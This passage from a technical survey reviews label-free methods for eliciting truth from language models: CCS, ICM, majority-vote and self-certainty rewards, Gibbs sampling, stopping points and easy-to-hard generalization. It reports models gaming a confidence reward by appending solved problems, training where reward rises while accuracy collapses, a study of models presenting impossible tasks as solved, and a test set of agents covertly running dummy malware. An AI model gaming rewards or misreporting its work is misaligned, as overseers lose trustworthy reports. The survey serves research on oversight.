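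On Mistral-7B, the method raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% when film reviews ended in random words, and from 56% to 77% when the prompt included Alice's opinion. PCA improved from 51% to 81% in the first case but only from 68% to 69% in the second. The method made almost no difference in the test with the three templates, because every text in a given run had the same instruction and the program could not sort the texts by it.

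Cluster normalisation assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the answer. This could fail if the clusters match the answers. For example, if one cluster contains only questions whose answer is "Yes", every "Yes" text in it is true, so subtracting their average removes information about truth along with the distraction. The method therefore needs a mixture of answers in every cluster, which is hard to verify without labels.

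### Deciding which prompts mean the same

Both ways of training for agreement depend on a list of prompts that mean the same thing. Hejabi and colleagues took theirs from a public collection of templates and assumed that the templates preserved the meaning. EleutherAI needed groups of equivalent statements. A model can write such lists. GPT-5.4 wrote some of Liu and Chu's paraphrases, and a program then checked how many words it had replaced. That check can't detect a paraphrase that changes the question, so somebody has to read the paraphrases or trust that the model preserved the meaning.

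A mistake in the list of equivalent prompts can make the result worse, because training for agreement teaches the model to ignore whatever differs between them. If someone listed "has a right" and "should have a right" as equivalent, training would push the model to ignore a distinction that matters. The default and literal templates for TruthfulQA pose the same difficulty, and researchers disagree about whether they are equivalent.

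People can usually judge whether two prompts mean the same thing without knowing the answers. Someone who can't do arithmetic can still see that "CLAIM" and "Claim" are interchangeable. This is harder in specialised subjects. A reader without mathematical training might think "continuous" and "uniformly continuous" mean the same thing, and would then train a model to give one answer to two different questions.

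## Candidate answers and the rules that relate them

Besides wording the question, people have to decide which answers a label-free method may give. CCS and ICM sort answers that people or programs have already supplied, usually using a rule about which ones conflict. Other methods let the model write its own answers and reward it when they agree, but someone must still decide when two answers count as the same.

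### Why CCS needs two answers and ICM a short list

CCS works only if exactly one of the two answers is right. Suppose a contrast pair offers Sydney and Melbourne as the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra, so an ideal probe would give both answers a probability of 0. Its consistency loss would be [0 − (1 − 0)]² = 1, the highest possible value, so training would push the probe towards accepting one of the two cities.

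ICM can handle more than two possible labels, but not many. Its search compares every permitted label for an example and tries combinations when two labels clash. True and False give at most four combinations, but the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would give a million. Qiu and colleagues add that calculating ICM's score takes too much computation unless there are few possible answers.

Wen and colleagues get around this by turning open questions into True-or-False ones, as with the pencil problem. They argue that developers can then use these judgments in reinforcement learning to train models for open-ended writing.

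### The limit on accuracy

A method that only selects can't be right about a question whose candidate set lacks the right answer. Let $C(q)$ be the candidate set for question $q$, $a^*(q)$ the right answer and $\hat a(q)$ the method's choice. Because the choice always comes from $C(q)$,

$$\Pr[\hat a = a^*] = \Pr[a^* \in C] \times \Pr[\hat a = a^* \mid a^* \in C] \le \Pr[a^* \in C]$$

If the candidate answers include the right one for 70% of questions, accuracy can't exceed 70%. A method that picks the right answer in 90% of those cases will be right 63% of the time overall.

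This limit applies to answering questions, not to marking claims true or false. If all four solutions to a problem are wrong, a method that marks each one False gets a perfect score on that problem without solving it. ICM's 77% on GSM8K likewise measures how many solutions the model judged correctly, not how many problems it could solve.

Further training can also overcome the limit. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on ICM's labels, and it could score replies that were not in any candidate set, although its scores may be less accurate for replies unlike its training examples.

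### Candidates from people and from models

Some complete lists of candidate answers take no expertise to write. A person who can't tell which of two blog posts a man wrote can still list both posts. But TruthfulQA includes right answers along with wrong ones, and supplying the right ones required knowing the facts. Someone listing the possible causes of an unexplained disease could easily leave out the real one.

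Sampling candidates from a model, as Wen and colleagues did for GSM8K, requires no such knowledge, but the candidates are then limited to what the model can produce. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) measured how often at least one of several attempts by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was correct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the rate was 45.5% with one attempt, 69.4% with five and 77.2% with ten. On the much harder 2026 AIME, a contest for strong American school students, ten attempts included a right answer only 4.2% of the time. A stronger model would do far better on these problems, but sampling will always supply the fewest right answers on the questions that are hardest for the model.

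Researchers can also introduce labels when they assemble the candidates. In the GSM8K test set used by Shrivastava and colleagues, each problem has one right solution and one wrong one. A method that exploited this would only have to decide which solution looked better, so they measured the effect of the consistency rule on the training set, where the candidates were more realistic.

### What the consistency rule adds

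When Wen and colleagues ran ICM without its consistency rule, the results depended heavily on the dataset. On Alpaca, where the model compares two replies, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and accuracy was only moderately lower. The best runs without the rule were often as good as those with it, but results without it varied more. Wen and colleagues therefore regard mutual predictability as the more important part of the score.

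An example with invented numbers shows why giving every claim the same label can score so well. Take 50 comparisons, each stated in both directions, which makes 100 claims. If every label is True, the model might predict each one with a probability of 0.99. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −1.0, or −50 after multiplying by the usual weight of 50. The formula counts each of the 50 contradictions twice, which lowers the total score to −150. A sensible set of labels with no contradictions, each predicted with a probability of 0.7, would score about −1,783, so the penalty for contradictions is far too small to make up the difference. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, which is why their search also repairs them as they arise.

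The rule can be useful even without ICM's search. Shrivastava and colleagues had the base model label the training examples without any help, corrected the labels with the rule and fine-tuned the model on the result. This almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

Rules differ in how much they narrow the choice, and in how much people must know to write them. Suppose a question has six candidate answers, no two of which can both be right:

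| Rule | Labellings left | What its author must know |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Nothing |
| At most one answer is true | 7 | That the answers conflict |
| Exactly one answer is true | 6 | Also that the list includes the right answer |
| Certain answers share a truth value, and the rest have the opposite one | 2 | Which answers are true or false together |

A person who can't answer the question could usually write the second rule. The third takes more knowledge unless the list is obviously complete, as with "Yes" and "No". Normally, only someone who already has the labels can write the last.

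### How the TruthfulQA rule reveals labels

A TruthfulQA question may have several true answers in different words, so the rule that two different answers cannot both be true can't hold literally for that dataset. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule ICM used there corresponds to the last row of the table, which requires two answers to have the same label exactly when their golden labels match.

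The rule removes most of the uncertainty about which group of answers is true, but doesn't settle it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which is the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and all the listed answers are wrong. The rule requires marking them all true or all false, so a model that recognises one obvious error will also mark the others correctly. The answers also contradict one another, which makes the all-true option look implausible and the correct option easier to choose.

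Pooling evidence in this way can improve accuracy a lot. If a model judges each of five answers correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, a majority of its five judgments will be right 94% of the time. In practice, errors on the same question are unlikely to be independent, so the benefit would normally be smaller.

The leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's success on TruthfulQA, because accuracy fell only moderately without the rule, and removing the rule also removes the leak. But the leak makes TruthfulQA a poor test of how much a rule written without labels would contribute.

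Applying any such rule to a new question requires several candidate answers. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that these may not be available when people use the model. For example, someone might ask only whether one claim is true. They therefore used the rule only to clean up training labels and had the model judge test claims one at a time. A developer could sample extra answers for comparison, using more compute, but the limit on sampled candidates would then apply.

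### Rewarding the most common answer

Developers often train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts whose final answer matches an answer key. Label-free versions replace the key with something the model produces itself. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues use a majority vote:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and counts identical answers.
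3. The most common answer becomes the label, even if it has less than half the votes.
4. Solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The model trains on 32 of them, and the process repeats.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test problems, without the answers. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's rose from 4.6% to 10.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

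Training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial votes. In a run on another contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial voting accuracy. This is consistent with the limit on selection, because voting can select only from answers the model has written, but training changes the answers it writes later.

Voting can also give mostly correct rewards when the winning answer is wrong, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME problems, the winning answer was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when one of them won the vote, most of the others differed from it and correctly received no reward.

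Even when 92% of rewards are correct, training can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten samples contain two 3s and eight other wrong answers, all different. 3 wins the vote. Eight of the ten rewards are correct, but training makes only the two solutions with the answer 3 more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round. The training also helps less on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

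### Deciding when two answers are equal

Before a program can count votes, people have to specify where the final answer appears and when two answers are the same. Suppose ten samples end as follows:

| Final answer | Samples | Votes if the program compares text | Votes if it compares numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 (together with 1/2) |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 6 (together with 0.5) |

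A program that compares answers as text picks 3 as the most common answer and rewards four samples, while one that compares them as numbers picks one half and rewards the other six. The choice of program therefore determines whether training pushes the model toward 3 or toward one half, even though the model, the question and the samples are the same.

A person who can't solve a math problem can usually still see that the answers 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. It's harder to tell whether two long formulas are equivalent, or whether "30" and "half an hour" should count as the same answer when the question didn't specify a unit. For essays or advice, there may be no useful notion of equality, since two good replies can have little in common.

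Another option in mathematics is to check the answer that wins the vote. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) reward that answer only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies it. When the check is inconclusive, they give the winning answer no credit and spread a different signal over the remaining answers. This blocks many wrong answers that win the vote, but it requires a formal statement of the problem, and if that statement is wrong, Lean could approve an answer to a different question.

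### Rewarding confidence

Using the model's confidence as the reward avoids both extracting answers and comparing them. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, do this with a method called Intuitor. They measure "self-certainty", which is high when the model's predictions for the next token are far from an even spread over its vocabulary:

$$\text{self-certainty}(o) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

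Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the output, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split of probability would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training favours those with above-average self-certainty.

Zhao and colleagues compared this reward with others by training Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent. LiveCodeBench tests how well a model writes programs, and CRUXEval tests how well it predicts what a program will output.

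| Source of reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Voting did almost as well as the answer key on mathematics. Self-certainty was slightly worse there but much better on programming, which wasn't in the training data.

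The model can also learn to raise its confidence without improving its answers. Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model was updated along with the one in training.

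### When these rewards stop working

Later studies found that preventing this trick isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues tested five rewards based on certainty, length or both, and every run eventually collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got worse from the start with all five. But Zuo and colleagues had used voting to raise the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%, so the failure can't be due to the model alone. The training problems also differed, so the cause is hard to isolate.

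One of the five rewards simply penalised long solutions. With Qwen3-8B, it raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% from training with an answer key, even though length doesn't directly measure correctness. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the penalty taught the model to finish within its limit of about 4,000 tokens instead of being cut off. If so, much of the gain came from finishing answers, and a similar gain from voting or confidence wouldn't show that those rewards had identified correct reasoning.

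Wrong labels seem to drive the collapse when voting determines the labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the answers chosen by vote falls steadily before the model's performance drops sharply. Training stayed stable when the researchers used the correct answers to identify and remove the wrong labels.

It also matters whether errors on different problems push the model the same way. Unrelated errors may largely cancel while shared ones accumulate, so *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines errors over whole batches of problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found evidence for this effect. Removing a direction of change shared by the problems prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This may explain why *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found such rewards safer on small, specialised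 datasets. But researchers still can't reliably predict when a vote will be good enough, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the lack of a formal account.

### Open-ended answers by Gibbs sampling

Qiu and colleagues keep ICM's idea that answers to different questions should support one another, but they don't use a list of candidate answers. They use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique that redraws one part of a collection at a time while holding the rest fixed. A program picks a question, shows the model the other questions with their current answers, and has it write a new answer. Repeating this tends to produce sets of answers that are easy to predict from one another.

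No program has to compare the answers. "0.5" in one solution can support "1/2" in another, provided the model treats them as equivalent. The candidate set becomes everything the model might write, so the limit is now the model's ability rather than a predefined list.

For their experiment, Qiu and colleagues used a faster variant that redraws many answers at once:

1. Start with an answer to each of 100 GSM8K problems.
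2. Pick 25 problems at random and put them into the prompt with their current answers.
3. Have the model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, write new answers to the other 75.
4. Replace the old answers and repeat, for 40 rounds in all.

In early trials, the answers sometimes converged on a narrow, poor set. The researchers therefore had the program draw each new answer from the current prompt or the initial one, with equal probability.

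Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy on the problems used rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. When the program kept 85 answers in the prompt and redrew only 15, accuracy reached just 27.7%. In a second set of runs, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 44.9% on the problems used, and from 30.5% to 38.1% on 200 problems that never appeared in the prompt. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but accuracy also improved on new problems. The gain may still reflect little more than better prompting, since Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on GSM8K with a different set-up.

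Qiu and colleagues matched final numbers only to score the results, so the method itself needed no answer key or test of equality. But they chose the model, the problems, how many answers to keep in each round, the amount of randomness, the number of rounds and the mixture with the initial prompt. They also had to decide which questions to group together, and another of their experiments shows how much that grouping can matter.

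They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and ran 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they picked a set-up in which the effect was especially clear, but the answers still became more alike without anyone asking for it. This couldn't have happened with True and False as the only options, because a short list of candidates also prevents a method from changing anything except the verdict.

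## Choosing the unlabelled examples, the settings and the stopping point

When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered scientific and emotional questions together, the emotional ones changed how it wrote about photosynthesis, although nobody had labelled any examples. Anyone who collects unlabelled examples has to decide which questions to combine, in what proportions, and whether each has an answer.

Some of these decisions can be made without knowing the answers. For example, for one of their opinion surveys, Mahbub and colleagues kept 180 questions that had results for all 13 countries and two or three answer options. They dropped questions with five-point scales because every way of grouping the points skewed the data. Balancing right and wrong answers is harder because it seems to require the labels.

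### Unequal numbers of right and wrong examples

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%, then tested whether each method could rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every one was wrong.

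The second result is surprising because subtracting each group's average should remove information about truth when all the answers are the same, just as it can within a single cluster. The same should happen when every solution is correct, so this effect can't explain why only one of the two cases went badly. Perhaps wrong solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are, which leaves some variation for a probe to detect, while correct solutions are more alike. Nobody has tested this explanation.

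The harmful case is also more likely in practice, because people looking for rare failures usually have a large collection of examples, most of them acceptable. Canavan and colleagues tested such a case with sequences of ten bash commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. In each sequence, GPT-4o mini had either tried to complete a system administrator's task honestly or, while appearing to do so, downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. The methods had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones.

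When 99% or 100% of the command sequences used for training were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger couldn't be affected by that proportion, and it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on a balanced set.

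These scores may overstate how well the methods recognise malware. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. This difference arose from how the researchers filtered existing data, and a method could use it to tell the sequences apart without recognising malware.

A training set with no malicious sequences would be a problem even with labels, because every label would be the same, but labels make a large difference once there are a few. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared labelled probes trained on a balanced set with probes given many extra negative examples as well. The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on each of two datasets when there were only 1 to 10 positive examples, but the benefit nearly disappeared with 50 or more. A labelled probe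 can make use of the extra ordinary examples because the labels identify them as ordinary.

Some label-free methods, like calibration to an even split, assume that the two answers are about equally common. In one version of bootstrapping, Shrivastava and colleagues took the model's predictions for 512 examples and kept the 64 most confident "True" and the 64 most confident "False" ones. If only 1% of the examples were malicious, the 512 would contain about five malicious ones, so about 59 of the 64 "malicious" labels would have to be wrong.

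As a possible remedy, Canavan and colleagues suggest having the model roughly label the examples, then resampling them to even out the numbers. They add that this could fail for the other reasons they study. For instance, if the rough labels follow a distracting feature, resampling will balance that feature instead of the one people care about.

### Questions without an answer

Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions with a well-defined answer. For a question without one, it is sensible to give both "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5, but the confidence loss in CCS pushes the probe towards one answer. ICM also has to label every example either True or False.

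Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political value claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. GPT-4o mini had rewritten the political claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. Each method gave every solution and political claim a truth score, which should be high for correct solutions, low for incorrect ones and in between for political claims.

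To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions. If $G$ is the set of scores for mathematics and $P$ the set for politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Some invented scores show how it behaves:

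| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half 1, half −1 | All 3 | 18% |

The first row shows the ideal result. In the second, the method's scores are as confident on politics as on mathematics. In the third, the method has mainly separated the two subjects. The measure doesn't depend on whether the mathematics scores are right, so Canavan and colleagues report it together with the AUROC on mathematics.

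Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8, but no method that lacked labels for this task reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two subjects had the same average score, 60% would mean the political scores were about four-fifths as spread out as the mathematics scores. Bootstrapping ranked the solutions well but was overconfident about politics, while CCS separated the examples by subject. As Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, the mixture is unrealistic, and the obvious difference between the two kinds of text probably encouraged that separation.

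They could have removed the political claims by hand, since a person can usually recognise a value judgement without knowing how to settle it. Factual questions the model can't answer are harder to remove. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) puts a statement in a third category, neither true nor false for a model, if the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. A statement about an obscure date might belong there for one model but not for another, so people would need to know what the model knows before they could sort the questions. They would also have to decide how much support is sufficient.

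The models in these experiments date from 2024, and stronger ones may be better at recognising when a question has no answer. But that would help only if their verdicts reflected it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), whose tests included Claude Fable 5.1, reports that models can recognise that a task is impossible and still present it as solved. That finding concerns models' ordinary written answers, but a label-free method that relies on a model's verdicts could have the same problem.

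### How researchers chose their settings

In supervised learning, developers usually try several settings and keep the one that scores best on labelled examples set aside for the purpose. Label-free methods need another basis for the choice. The papers on CCS, ICM and bootstrapping don't always have one:

| Setting | Choice | Basis | Known answers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer for CCS | Last layer (Burns and colleagues) | Simplicity | No |
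| Layer for CCS | Best-scoring layer (Wen and colleagues) | Test accuracy | Yes |
| Layer for all probes | Best layer for CCS on ordinary GSM8K (Canavan and colleagues) | Performance on GSM8K | Yes |
| Which of ten CCS probes to keep | Lowest loss (Burns and colleagues) | The method's own loss | No |
| Template for CCS with few examples | Template with the most accurate direct answers (Burns and colleagues) | Accuracy | Yes |
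| Weight α in ICM | 50, or 20 to 30 if the search is slow (Wen and colleagues) | Speed of the search | No |
| Random starting labels in ICM | Eight (Wen and colleagues) | Performance in early trials | Apparently |
| Rounds of bootstrapping | Two (Shrivastava and colleagues) | Further rounds added 2 points at most | Yes |

Choosing settings without labels can reduce accuracy. CCS did better in the middle layers than in the last one on T5 and UnifiedQA, two of the models that Burns and colleagues tested. When absurd answers preceded the question, CCS stayed accurate in the half of UnifiedQA that processes the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the half that generates the output. In this case, the researchers had picked the more accurate half without labels, by choosing the one with the lower loss.

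CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, but only with a template that the researchers had chosen for its accuracy on examples with known answers. Someone without labels might choose a worse template.

Settings don't have to be tuned separately for each task. Mahbub and colleagues used one configuration of ICM, with α at 50 and eight starting labels, for six models and four datasets. If settings carry over to new tasks, people can tune them on labelled tasks and reuse them on unlabelled ones. Mahbub and colleagues warn that very different subjects might need new settings. Without labels, people couldn't easily tell which subjects those are.

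### The failed ICM reruns

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. On the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, accuracy reached about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues that they had had similar problems.

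The reruns suggest that something outside the listed settings matters, perhaps a detail of the code or the prompt. Whatever it is, it is part of the specification, even though nobody has written it down. The reruns don't show that ICM is generally broken. One of its original authors had reproduced the findings with different code, and Mahbub and colleagues later used it successfully.

Shrivastava and colleagues could have reported 75% accuracy by stopping the Alpaca run at its peak. They considered this unfair because finding the peak takes correct labels, and a label-free method can't assume that people have enough of them. The period of high accuracy was also short, so a guess at the stopping point could easily have missed it.

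ICM's own coherence score, the obvious substitute, is not a dependable guide to accuracy. In one experiment, Mahbub and colleagues obtained the real survey answers to four of the questions ICM was least certain about, then ran the search again with those answers fixed. For Nigeria, accuracy on other questions rose by over 30 points while the coherence score fell, so a person choosing between the two runs by score would have kept the less accurate one. But when the researchers compared three ways of choosing which questions to ask people, the one with the highest coherence score also had the highest accuracy in each of the three countries they tested.

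### Knowing when to stop

Reinforcement learning without labels has the same difficulty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the model's most common answer to each problem as the label. At first, the model improved as much as one trained with an answer key. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. The researchers varied four settings across five label-free rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

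Some collapses would be visible without labels. A model rewarded for the probability of its whole answer began giving very short answers, and one rewarded for low uncertainty about each token began to repeat itself. Voting and self-certainty led to a slower decline that would be harder to notice.

The model stayed stable for all 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. The smaller sets changed the model less overall. Even when the researchers chose 32 problems on which the initial vote was nearly always wrong, the model improved on two separate contests. People can limit the number of problems without any labels, but the researchers needed known answers to discover that this helps, and they tested it on only one small model.

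The same work proposes a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the point in training when reward accuracy drops below 1%. Models that collapse later also gain more from ordinary training with an answer key, so a short run can help developers choose a model. As defined, the measure requires correct answers, because the researchers determine a reward's accuracy by comparing it with the reward that the correct answer would have earned. They nevertheless say that this way of choosing a model requires no correct answers.

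Changing the reward may also help. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) traces part of the trouble to a loss of variety, since a model trained on its own most common answers gradually stops producing alternatives, including correct ones. The researchers therefore added a reward for novelty. After training on the 2024 AIME without answers, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 17.1% on the 2025 contest, compared with 4.6% after training by majority vote alone. Such a change could make the stopping point less critical, but a developer would still have to find it.

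Bootstrapping with repeated fine-tuning sometimes collapsed on large training sets. Shrivastava and colleagues found that labelling the examples once and keeping those labels prevented the collapse, but with small training sets the simplest version of the method did significantly worse with fixed labels. A developer without labels would have to choose between the two procedures without knowing whether repeated fine-tuning would collapse.

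### Silent failures and how people can check for them

Without labels, a developer has no test score to reveal that a method has failed. The failed method still produces a complete set of confident labels, and its own measure of success may look excellent. Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test it on real cases, so its weakness might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

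Reading the outputs may not help much. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compared confident right and wrong answers from a language model that runs on users' own devices, and found them statistically equivalent on 15 features that a user could see. The study tested only one model, but it shows that a person can't count on errors looking different.

People can still test whether a method depends on a particular feature by adding that feature to the prompt. For example, they could state that a professor agrees with one of two solutions, then change which solution the professor agrees with and count how many verdicts change. They don't need to know which solution is right. If many verdicts change, the method depends on the professor's opinion. If few do, that feature has little effect, but the method may still depend on another that nobody thought to test. For instance, methods that were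 barely affected by a change of tense could still depend on the professor's opinion.

Planting whole examples with known answers tests accuracy more directly. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this in astronomy, where a program must separate real events in the sky from false detections. The available labels were unreliable because some detections labelled false were real. The researchers therefore inserted artificial events and kept the version of the program that missed the fewest of them. The same approach could provide a stopping point for a language model that looks for malicious commands. This test can't reveal false alarms, because a program that called everything real would miss nothing. The planted examples may also differ from real ones in ways that make them easier to find, as the command sequences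 did.

A set of easy cases that people can judge would catch the worst failures. With 100 such cases, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, which is small enough to tell 75% accuracy from 46%. But easy cases can't distinguish a method that finds the truth from one that finds what people believe, because what people believe about easy questions is true. If people use the cases to choose settings or a stopping point, those cases are serving as labels, and the final test needs new cases.

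Finally, people can examine how the model interprets a principle, perhaps with help from AI systems, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The most informative cases are those where two readings of the principle lead to different labels. In the pencil problem, a reviewer could look at solutions that reach 5 through a mistake. If the model labels them True, it is judging only the final number, and the developers can reword the prompt. Such a review can show that the model has misunderstood the request in cases the reviewer understands, but not whether it applies the right reading correctly to a proof the reviewer can't follow.

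## Labels on easy examples compared with unlabelled hard examples

A reviewer who can't follow a difficult proof can usually still mark an easy one. People could label the cases they can judge, train the model on those, and hope that it applies the same concept to the rest. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. It is the main alternative to label-free methods when nobody can label the hard cases.

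### Two ways to ask about a long program

Suppose a company wants a model to judge whether programs match their descriptions. Its programmers can reliably check 20-line programs but not 2,000-line ones.

The developers could have the programmers mark 500 short programs as correct or incorrect, train the model on those verdicts, and then give it long programs. Or they could collect 500 long programs, write "This program is correct" after each, and run a label-free method such as ICM. They could add a rule that two programs for the same task can't both be correct if they give different outputs for the same input. A computer could apply that rule by running the programs, as long as the task allows only one right output for each input.

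| | Labels on short programs | A description over unlabelled long programs |
|---|---|---|
| What conveys the concept | The verdicts, plus any wording around them | The wording |
| Borderline cases, such as a program that fails on an empty list | Settled, if the labelled programs include some | Left to the model's understanding of "correct" |
| Faults found only in long programs, such as two distant parts that store dates differently | Missing from the training examples | Present, but unmarked |
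| A wrong concept that would fit just as well | "A programmer would approve this" | Any coherent and prominent property, such as tidiness |

### How far easy labels carried in 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested easy labels on four public sets of questions. Most of their results come from Llama 2 70B, a base model now far behind the best. They compared three accuracies on hard questions: with easy labelled examples, with hard labelled examples, and with no examples. From these they calculated the "supervision gap recovered":

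$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

If a model scores 50% without examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

There is no single measure of difficulty, so the study used seven. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh reflects how well smaller models predict the answer after training on varying amounts of data. The measures correlated only weakly, but on every measure, models did worse on harder questions.

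With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama 2 recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Easy examples worked as well as hard ones on school science, and high-school examples worked as well as college ones on college questions. The weakest result came from fine-tuning on GSM8K, where the easy problems took two or three steps and the hard ones six to eleven. Easy examples also helped less when the difference in difficulty was larger. For college science and mathematics, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

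Hase and colleagues found that easy labels sometimes did better than hard ones when hard labels cost more or were wrong more often. When they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. On the college questions, easy labels also did better when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

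Earlier researchers had often found that models trained on easy problems did poorly on harder ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had learned much more during pretraining, so a few easy examples were enough to elicit knowledge it already had.

Both ends of their scale are low. The bottom is a model given no examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues later found that even randomly labelled examples can close more than half of a similar gap. Hase's team found that trivially simple prompts in the right format gave different results from harder ones, so the format isn't the whole explanation, but this doesn't show how much the correct labels contributed. The top is low because Hase's team had to save most of the hard questions for testing and fine-tuned on only 160. Shrivastava's team found that a model can learn things from tens of thousands of correct labels that it doesn't learn from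 a small set.

The researchers also couldn't rule out that the test questions had appeared in the models' training text. Every hard question had a reliable human answer, which they needed for scoring, and they warn that the results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems.

### Probes trained on Alice's easy questions

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a probe trained on easy questions would still find the truth when the questions were harder and the model's output was wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they introduced the models used in EleutherAI's work on paraphrases, which answered truthfully for Alice and made systematic errors for Bob.

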